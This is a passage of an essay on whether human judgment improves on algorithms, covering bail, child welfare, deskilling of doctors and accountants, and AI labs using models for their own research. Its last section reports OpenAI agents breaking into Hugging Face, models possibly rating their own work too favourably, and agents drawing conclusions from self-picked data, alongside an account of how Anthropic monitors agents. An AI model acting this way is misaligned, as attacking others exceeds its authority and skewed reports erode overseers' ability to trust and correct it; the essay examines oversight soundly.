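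Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how almost all low-scoring defendants behave. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given score were released.

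An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm because its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 41%.

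The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing about a defendant who had been released and then arrested for a serious violent offence, becoming more likely to detain other people with low scores.

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The judges most likely to be in this group overrode it about as often as the others, but they seem to have made better use of facts it left out. Asked what they considered in setting cash bail, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant had any money. The weaker ones reported putting far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

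*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence about what these judges do better only suggestive, because ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people.

Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed another experiment, which randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations. Seeing them didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. A court can't tell from Angelova and colleagues' results whether its own judges or tool would predict better.

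Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a release goes wrong. A judge who overrides the tool lacks this protection, so she may follow it even when she has good reason to disagree.

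### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The score estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. When the score for placement is 18 or higher, staff who don't want to investigate need a supervisor's approval.

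The county later discovered that some database queries feeding the tool had returned zero when they should have returned a count, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led the county to open a case, compared with 15% of the others.

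The screeners were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that required a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those that required it only because of the fault. The second figure is lower, as it should be, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe a slight automation bias in the cases that needed approval. They also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the screeners' decisions than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

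This is encouraging, but the tool was broken. The screeners often recognised when a score differed from what a working tool would have given, but the studies don't show that their overrides would improve on a working tool's predictions, something most of the bail judges failed to do.

The screeners had some advantages over the hiring managers. The managers had résumés and interviews as well as the score, but they learned little from them about how long someone would stay, and they had no obvious way to check the score. The screeners could open the county's records and find the earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. They had also heard what the caller said and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired later would do as well.

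The kind of mistake probably mattered too. Someone can look up a missing family history, but a manager can't look up whether an applicant will quit. People may well be better at noticing when a tool's information is wrong than at improving on its forecast when the information is right.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681. It compared workers who had a working algorithm to help them decide which reports to investigate with workers who didn't. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when workers had the algorithm. These workers directed more investigations toward children at greater risk, but they didn't follow the predictions mechanically. Notes of their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other information that complemented the score.

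Injuries are a more convincing measure than agreement with a corrected score, because the service exists to prevent harm. Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. That conclusion relies on calculations of what automation would have done, because workers made the decisions in the trial.

### People and AI compared with either alone

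Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

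On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.27 when people chose between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination was 0.19 ahead, though this could be chance.

Adding the AI usually helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made things worse when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research project, where the AI was equally accurate on both.

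| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

People working with an AI on hotel reviews got four fewer right per 100 than the AI did alone, because they changed more of its right answers than its wrong ones. On birds, the AI alone got 73 right per 100, and people working with it got 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain both results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

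Radiologists have also had trouble deciding when to overrule an algorithm. According to an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, an AI system's assessments didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. The assessments helped when the AI was confident but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain, and those are the cases an employer might keep a person involved to handle.

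A follow-up analysis of generative AI studies, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall looks larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap. The shortfall estimate also uses only 171 results, because most of the studies never measured how the AI did by itself.

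AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and say larger independent checks are needed. Some of the figures may therefore be wrong, though errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work this way in advance. In most of the others, the AI gave a complete answer and a person then decided whether to accept it, as recruiters do with a shortlist. Dividing the work may be better, but the studies that did so could also have differed in other ways.

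Both analyses use a demanding comparison. An employer can't know whether the software alone or its staff alone would do better without testing each separately. Many employers have presumably tested neither. They may see that staff do better with the software than they did before and conclude that the staff are improving on the software.

### Accuracy and authorship

If an organisation has agreed on what counts as a right decision, and a tool makes more right decisions than its staff, overrides usually do harm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year in the judges' city. It is hard to justify allowing those cases just because a person ought to decide.

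An organisation can defer to a tool and still make its own decisions. A firm might decide that it wants people who will stay, confirm that a test predicts this, and limit how often managers may overrule it. That firm has set its own criterion and knows why it rejects people. Its hiring decisions may be more its own than those of a firm whose managers each follow their own preferences. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might restrict exceptions, but they warn that this could demoralise managers and waste what some of them know. Someone at the firm must also notice if the test stops working.

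One of the better arguments for keeping some human discretion is that tools are built on past data, and conditions change. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when it had little historical data or the environment was uncertain. But they also did harm by giving in to pressure. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, only 7% of the managers' overrides for company-owned stores went downward, which generally meant not stocking a product the model recommended, compared with 37% for independent stores. The downward overrides at independent stores matched the owners' preferences, but the rejected products would often have sold.

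The earlier example can help show when discretion is worth keeping to protect against faults in the algorithm. The manager who corrects 40 mistakes and spoils 60 right answers leaves her firm with 20 fewer right decisions per 1,000 cases. Suppose a fault cuts the algorithm's score from 850 right to 600, and she then corrects 200 mistakes while still spoiling 60 right answers. The firm ends up with 740 right decisions, 140 more than the algorithm would have made alone. Her overrides therefore produce a net gain only if such faults affect more than one batch of 1,000 in eight. If faults are rarer, the firm would do better to have her look for them than to let her reverse the algorithm's decisions all year.

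The example also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that she intervenes more effectively as the algorithm gets worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. The Allegheny screeners did better, but they could see the records.

Some apparent mistakes are decisions about something the score leaves out. In Allegheny, screeners were supposed to consider the risk score along with recent investigations and available resources. A screener might leave a high-scoring report alone because a colleague visited the family last week. She isn't disputing the score, and her decision shouldn't be counted as an error just because it departs from the score.

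A risk score can also make people neglect other aims. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes laboratory research by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed how people weighed risk against competing considerations. That shift can undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions improve.

But "other aims" can also be an excuse for poor decisions. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges who did worse than the algorithm were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, and found that the more accurate judges tended to be fairer as well. They could check this only because fairness was a specific, measurable aim. A manager who says she was looking for something the test doesn't measure should at least be able to say what it was.

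Legitimacy is another reason for keeping a person in charge. A defendant may be entitled to have a person hear him and decide, even if a formula would be right more often. Weizenbaum would have agreed, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 analysis that legal and ethical reasons can rule out full automation. But this argument depends on the person listening. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

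All these comparisons assume that people agree on what "better" means. Bail suited Angelova and colleagues' method because the law gives judges a single aim that researchers can measure. They point out that discretion is much harder to assess in sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims at once. Some of the strongest evidence against overriding algorithms therefore comes from settings where someone had already decided most of what matters. We can't assume that 90% of sentencing judges would also do worse than a formula, or that they would do better, because there is no agreed measure to compare them by.

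Even in bail, the law hadn't settled what share of defendants to release. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so a defendant's chance of going home depended partly on which judge was on shift, and probably nobody had decided that it should. A risk score can't determine the right release rate, just as a credit score can't determine where a lender should set its threshold. People with the authority to set the rate could debate it openly, choose one, and then use the tool to rank defendants. They would keep the judgment and delegate only the effort.

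## Whether staff can still judge after long use of automation

People often learn to judge work by doing it, so an organisation that delegates only the effort may later lose some of the judgment too. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could spot faulty scores partly because they had assessed families before the tool existed. In the puzzle experiments, people accepted wrong answers that many of them could have caught, but staff who have relied on a system for years may no longer be able to catch its mistakes. Researchers have reported signs of this in Polish hospitals and at an accounting firm.

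### Doctors working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The figures here come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They found adenomas in 226 of the 795 earlier examinations (28.4%) and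 145 of the 648 later ones (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study had no comparison group of doctors whose hospitals never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter, such as the mix of patients, could explain the drop. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds about 31% lower after the AI arrived, but this adjustment doesn't account for differences they didn't include.

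Detection rates depend heavily on why patients are examined. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found larger polyps in about 55% of patients they were following up after earlier polyps or cancer, and in about 28% of patients with symptoms. If these were the only two groups, cutting the share of follow-up patients from 30% to 10% would lower detection by more than five percentage points without any change in skill. That would be a big shift in three months, so a change in patients could more easily explain part of the Polish drop than all of it.

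The study drew published replies, including letters by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and by Levartovsky and Kopylov. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

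### Newer studies of colonoscopy

The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors at three clinics perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is more convenient than counting adenomas because it doesn't depend on laboratory results.

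| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss might therefore be temporary. They also cite research in which people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the marker, they could probably break it. But doctors at a hospital that uses AI every day would still be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the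 system went down.

The trial may also have been a weak test. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, and some doctors disliked its sound alerts, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into their careers by the last phase and might have improved anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

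A study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, conflicts with the Polish result more directly. After a hospital introduced AI, detection in examinations without AI held steady over three years. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", although Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can change for other reasons over that long. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish study is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it is not enough to conclude that AI generally makes them worse.

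### Accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of lost skill at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. Some of the firm's accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars.

A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years (depreciation), but the tax rules may spread it differently from the company's own accounts. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The accounts write off €10,000 a year, while the tax rules allow €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the tax write-offs exceed those in the accounts by €23,750, and somebody has to record the difference. If nobody does so for several years, the mismatch becomes hard to trace.

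In 2008 AccComp adopted software that did all this. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose depreciation methods, and the software calculated the figures and produced finished tax reports. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. In 2015 managers who wanted fewer systems replaced it with a general accounting system. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old software.

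Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. One accountant said they hadn't known that the software recorded these differences, or that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in the software supplier's consultants to trace the errors and produce correct reports.

### How the skill faded unnoticed

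The accountants had gradually stopped following the calculations, keeping up with the law and checking the reports. One tuned out during internal training because the software already took care of the content. Another pasted the software's suggested replies into her answers to the tax agency. The agency had often queried errors and unclear entries before the software arrived. Those queries then almost disappeared, so the accountants lost a regular reminder of what they didn't understand.

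The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could always look something up. An employer that buys a system with good explanations should therefore check whether staff read them.

AccComp did take some precautions. It made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the rest, but it only encouraged the others to attend and never tested what they knew. Managers saw no reason to spend more on training because the reports arrived quickly and without errors. The designated accountant was unhappy about the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

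The head of the unit knew the subject well and was surprised by how little her staff knew about it. When she asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the software's report. The accountants failed the test of reasons because they were responsible for the figures but couldn't say what had produced them.

To recover their skills, the accountants studied the law and the old software's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and used old client files to work out how the software had reached its figures. AccComp made training compulsory and had staff write their own manuals. The accountants were clearly improving by mid-2017, around two years after the switch. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, this time expecting each team to understand it.

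Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reconstructed the story from interviews held between 2016 and 2020. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and nobody had tested their skills beforehand. The case also can't show how common such losses are. The researchers came across it by accident while studying automation in general, and a firm that never withdrew its software might have lost the same skill without anyone finding out. However, the errors in clients' accounts are evidence of the loss beyond the accountants' memories.

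### Why reviewing may not be enough practice

Staff need to know how to do a task to review a system's work on it, but reviewing may not give them enough practice to keep that knowledge. An accountant who prepares ten reports a week by hand gets about 500 chances a year to practise. If software prepares them instead and gets one in 250 wrong, about two reports a year will contain mistakes, and she will learn from those only if she notices them. She could recalculate every report to stay in practice, but then the software would save her very little work.

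Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Reliable software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and their skill declines. They then find the task harder to do alone, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. A similar circle operates in the firm, where good results make managers less inclined to enforce training. Either circle may not affect the quality of the work until the software fails or is removed.

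New staff may never acquire the skill. One of AccComp's accountants had been at the firm for 15 years and had learned the work by doing it before the software arrived. Two others joined the department around the time the software was introduced. They could handle ordinary depreciation but had little incentive to learn the difficult cases, even though they were legally responsible for many clients' records. If a firm keeps its software long enough, all its reviewers will be in this position.

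AI can also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. One possible explanation for the difference is that a trainee can see the polyp inside the marker and learn what she missed, while an accountant who receives a finished tax form sees only the result.

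### A measure of lost skill

An employer could try to detect whether staff are losing their judgment by comparing how they perform with AI, without it, and without it again later. Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose a set of measures for this in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*. They use "amplification" for cases where a person and an AI together outperform either alone while the person's own ability holds up, and "delegation" for cases where the AI increasingly does the reasoning.

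Let *H* be the person's score alone, *A* the AI's score alone, and *T* their score together. The first measure is the gain over whichever does better alone:

*(T − max(H, A)) / max(H, A)*

In their example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI diagnoses 80%, and the two together diagnose 92%. The gain over the AI alone is *(0.92 − 0.80)/0.80*, or 15%. The second measure, the dependency ratio *A/T*, divides the AI's accuracy by that of the two together, and is about 0.87 here. They treat values between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that the AI dominates.

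The third measure tracks the person's unaided score over time:

*(H₂ − H₁) / (t₂ − t₁)*

where *H₁* and *H₂* are her scores in tests at times *t₁* and *t₂* with the AI switched off. Suppose the engineer scores 60% a year later, but still reaches 92% with the AI. The gain and the dependency ratio haven't changed, because neither depends on her own score as long as the AI does better than she does. Only the third measure shows that she has lost ten points in a year.

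This measure is the most useful of the three, and the Polish researchers made essentially the same comparison. The formula turns their result into a loss of about two percentage points a month. Two tests can't establish a trend, however. If the loss continued at that pace, the doctors would find no adenomas after 14 months, which is absurd. The measure also needs a comparison group when people are still learning. A trainee who improves from 50% to 60% while using AI seems to be doing fine, but she might have reached 70% without it.

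The dependency ratio has a more basic problem. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the ratio can't fall below 0.9, because nobody can score more than 100%. The AI would therefore count as dominant even if the person corrected all its mistakes.

Di Santi and Florida's evidence comes entirely from a computer simulation. Simulated workers gained skill by doing tasks themselves, gained much less when they used AI, and could lose skill through disuse. In the original model, workers and AI together never did better than the best of them alone, whatever the settings. This was almost inevitable, because a worker who used AI got the AI's result. When Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill improve on that result, a gain appeared in 46% of runs. They acknowledge that the simulation can't be used to estimate how fast real people lose skills.

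In the simulation, workers who always used AI ended up with very little skill, yet their measured rate of skill loss was close to zero. The reported figures came from the end of the simulation, when these workers probably had little skill left to lose. An employer that starts testing several years after introducing AI could also find almost no decline and be falsely reassured. To detect the earlier loss, it would need scores from before AI was introduced, or at least from comparable people who don't use it.

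### Skills that can safely lapse

Some skills are not worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of cursive handwriting after typing arrived and manual gear-changing after automatic cars did. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen says that letting go of obsolete skills is necessary to benefit from technology. An accountant who practises long division by hand every week could spend that time learning something more useful.

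Most offices have let much of their staff's mental arithmetic lapse without serious harm. Calculators rarely get a sum wrong, the rules of arithmetic don't change, and anyone can check a doubtful answer on another machine. Staff don't need to be able to multiply 387 by 46 in their heads, but they still need enough number sense to notice that 178,020 is too big when they have typed an extra zero.

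Similarly, AccComp's accountants could have become slow at calculating depreciation without serious harm, as long as they remembered that the accounts and the tax figures could differ and that somebody had to record the difference. A rough understanding of the task may be enough to notice that a number looks wrong, but they couldn't notice that this entry was missing without knowing that it was required.

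Some organisations might try to identify these skills by asking how easily a task can be written down as rules. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, include this in a protocol they developed at the bank Santander's AI research lab. They score the risk of losing experience-based knowledge as

*0.4(1 − k) + 0.3i + 0.3c*

where *k* is how far the knowledge can be written down, *i* is how irreversible its loss would be, and *c* is how critical the role is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 or more means that the organisation should keep the human role. But if the knowledge can be written down completely, the score can't exceed 0.6, however critical the role is. AccComp's software had turned most of the task into rules, so this test would probably have let the firm automate it. A separate part of the protocol asks whether people could take over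 if the system failed, and that might have caught the problem. The weights reflect the lab's own judgment, and the paper applies the protocol only to stylised examples.

It matters more whether anyone could detect a serious error without the skill. In mental arithmetic, a second calculator can usually catch the error. In colonoscopy, the doctor's own eye is the main protection against a polyp that the AI fails to mark, so unaided detection matters even if the AI never breaks down. If AI helped doctors find many more dangerous growths overall, patients might be better off despite some loss of unaided skill. The experienced doctors in Norway got no such benefit, so nothing would have offset any loss of their skill.

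A firm's staff may safely forget how a tax calculation works while the rules stay the same and the supplier keeps the software up to date. But if the law changes or the supplier closes, someone has to know enough to judge the replacement. AccComp's accountants took about two years to relearn their task, with help from the old files and the supplier's consultants, which another firm might not have.

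## AI companies that hand research to their own models

AccComp found out how much its accountants had forgotten only after it dropped the software. Some AI companies are trying to detect such losses sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use their current models to help develop the next ones. In September 2026 both published figures on how much of that research the models now do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research in *When AI Builds AI* as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

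### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company describes as a prototype, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels, which run from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it does everything without a person, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

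Anthropic applied this scale to records of its work, including Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating on at least another 64%. Anthropic reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured.

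A share like this depends on what one counts. If Claude leads nine one-hour tasks and people lead one 31-hour task, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but less than a quarter of the hours. The long task, such as working out which model to train next, might also be the most important.

The bigger difficulty for authorship is that effort and judgment can both reach AL4. A researcher might ask Claude to convert a training script to a new format. Claude can do nearly all of this from one sentence, and she can easily check whether the script still runs, so she has delegated effort. She might also ask it why a model has started giving shorter answers. Claude can again start from one sentence, but it has to decide which explanations are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question. Either kind of task could account for most of the rise to 26%. Breaking the figure down by Epoch AI's categories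 would only partly help, because a task that counts as building or running something can also involve judgment.

Claude may rate its own work too favourably, and the records could mislead any rater in either direction. A researcher who corrects Claude in a quick exchange may never mention it on Slack, which would make Claude's share of the work look too large. If she writes "I ran the tests" when Claude ran them, its share would look too small. People who did the work could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, and outsiders could compare the two sets. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own staff.

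METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the results of a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. The index at least draws on records of what people did rather than their impressions of how much Claude helps them.

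Humans still supervise work at AL4, but the volume is large. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reached a person.

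Besides those 50 agent transcripts, researchers at Anthropic presumably look at what their own agents produce. The monitoring exists to catch threats, so it wouldn't block an agent that honestly drew the wrong conclusion from a badly chosen dataset. Catching that mistake is up to the researcher.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth following up, and decide when to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

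The claim about pausing has good support. OpenAI found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. But an attack on another company is hard to overlook once someone has found it, while a poor reason for abandoning an experiment can go unnoticed in a log for years.

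OpenAI also reports that, over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4–8 hours needed at least one human intervention. This supports the claim that people are still directing the work, but how strongly depends on what they did. Supplying a missing password and rejecting the agent's whole approach would each count as an intervention. If nobody intervened in a task, the agent may have needed no help, or nobody may have looked closely enough to see that it did.

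OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring success, but outcomes are most often uncertain when the task calls for judgment. The figures therefore probably reflect the effort OpenAI delegates more than the judgment it delegates.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and a judgment can take very few of them. "The first method doesn't work, so I'll try the second" takes a dozen or so tokens, while the code for the second method may take thousands. The measure therefore doesn't show how much the agents' planning shaped the research.

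The volume of agent work also limits how closely people can follow it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking would have just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. That is much longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged, and it could be plenty if the agent spent most of the hour waiting for a program to finish. But it would hardly be enough to find out why an agent had chosen one dataset over another.

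Researchers also seem to be asking their colleagues for less help. One of the main internal channels for technical support now gets fewer posts, and one team has stopped holding the office hours where it helped others fix their experiments. OpenAI presents this as time saved, and much of it surely is, but researchers may also have fewer conversations in which a colleague asks why they are running an experiment.

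### Setting priorities and judging results

Suppose a research lead decides the next model should invent fewer citations. An agent picks two methods to try. It tests the first on 30 questions it wrote itself, sees no improvement and drops it. The second method does better, so the agent proposes trying it on legal citations next. The lead reads in the agent's report that the first method "showed no effect" and approves the proposal.

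She decided to work on citations, but the decision to drop the first method wasn't hers by any of the three tests. The agent decided what counted as evidence, she can't explain the result beyond repeating the summary, and she would have objected to the 30 questions if she had known about them. Her next priority depends on this result. After several rounds, most of what she believes about which methods work comes from agents' summaries, much as the police commanders in Birmingham depended on one officer's account of a call. OpenAI could truthfully say that people set its priorities even if agents had supplied nearly all the premises behind those priorities.

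Setting priorities isn't enough when the models also judge the results. OpenAI's claim that people judge which results to pursue therefore matters more than its claim about priorities, but it is much harder to check from outside. People can choose among the results that agents report without judging whether those results are sound.

A priority can also emerge without anyone setting it. Mint reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part of that research and development. Managers might have chosen these shares, or the shares might have resulted from thousands of smaller choices about which experiments to run. As agents make more of those choices, they will have more influence on the overall split. Measuring the split at least lets people decide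 whether they want it.

One could object that research directors have always worked like this, since none of them rereads all her staff's data. Nor does she need to when she can define success in advance. If the task is to train a model of the same quality in less time, she can time the training and test the model, and it matters little who chose the method. AI has improved very quickly at tasks with a definite answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

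Choosing the priority and the measure may well be enough for authorship in work of this kind. It is unclear how much of AI development is like this and how much depends on open-ended questions, where someone has to decide what would count as an answer.

### Two open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when people set the question and agents do nearly everything else. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the tables of data going into a model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage, and additional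 computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The original authors noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

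The agents were bad at judging results. They abandoned reasonable hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. The agent working on changes in data tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

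AI reviewers caught many of these problems. Each agent could show its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. The first agent needed to rethink its approach, but it responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, McDonald saw bad reasons but couldn't change the outcome, whereas these agents could have started again with better data.

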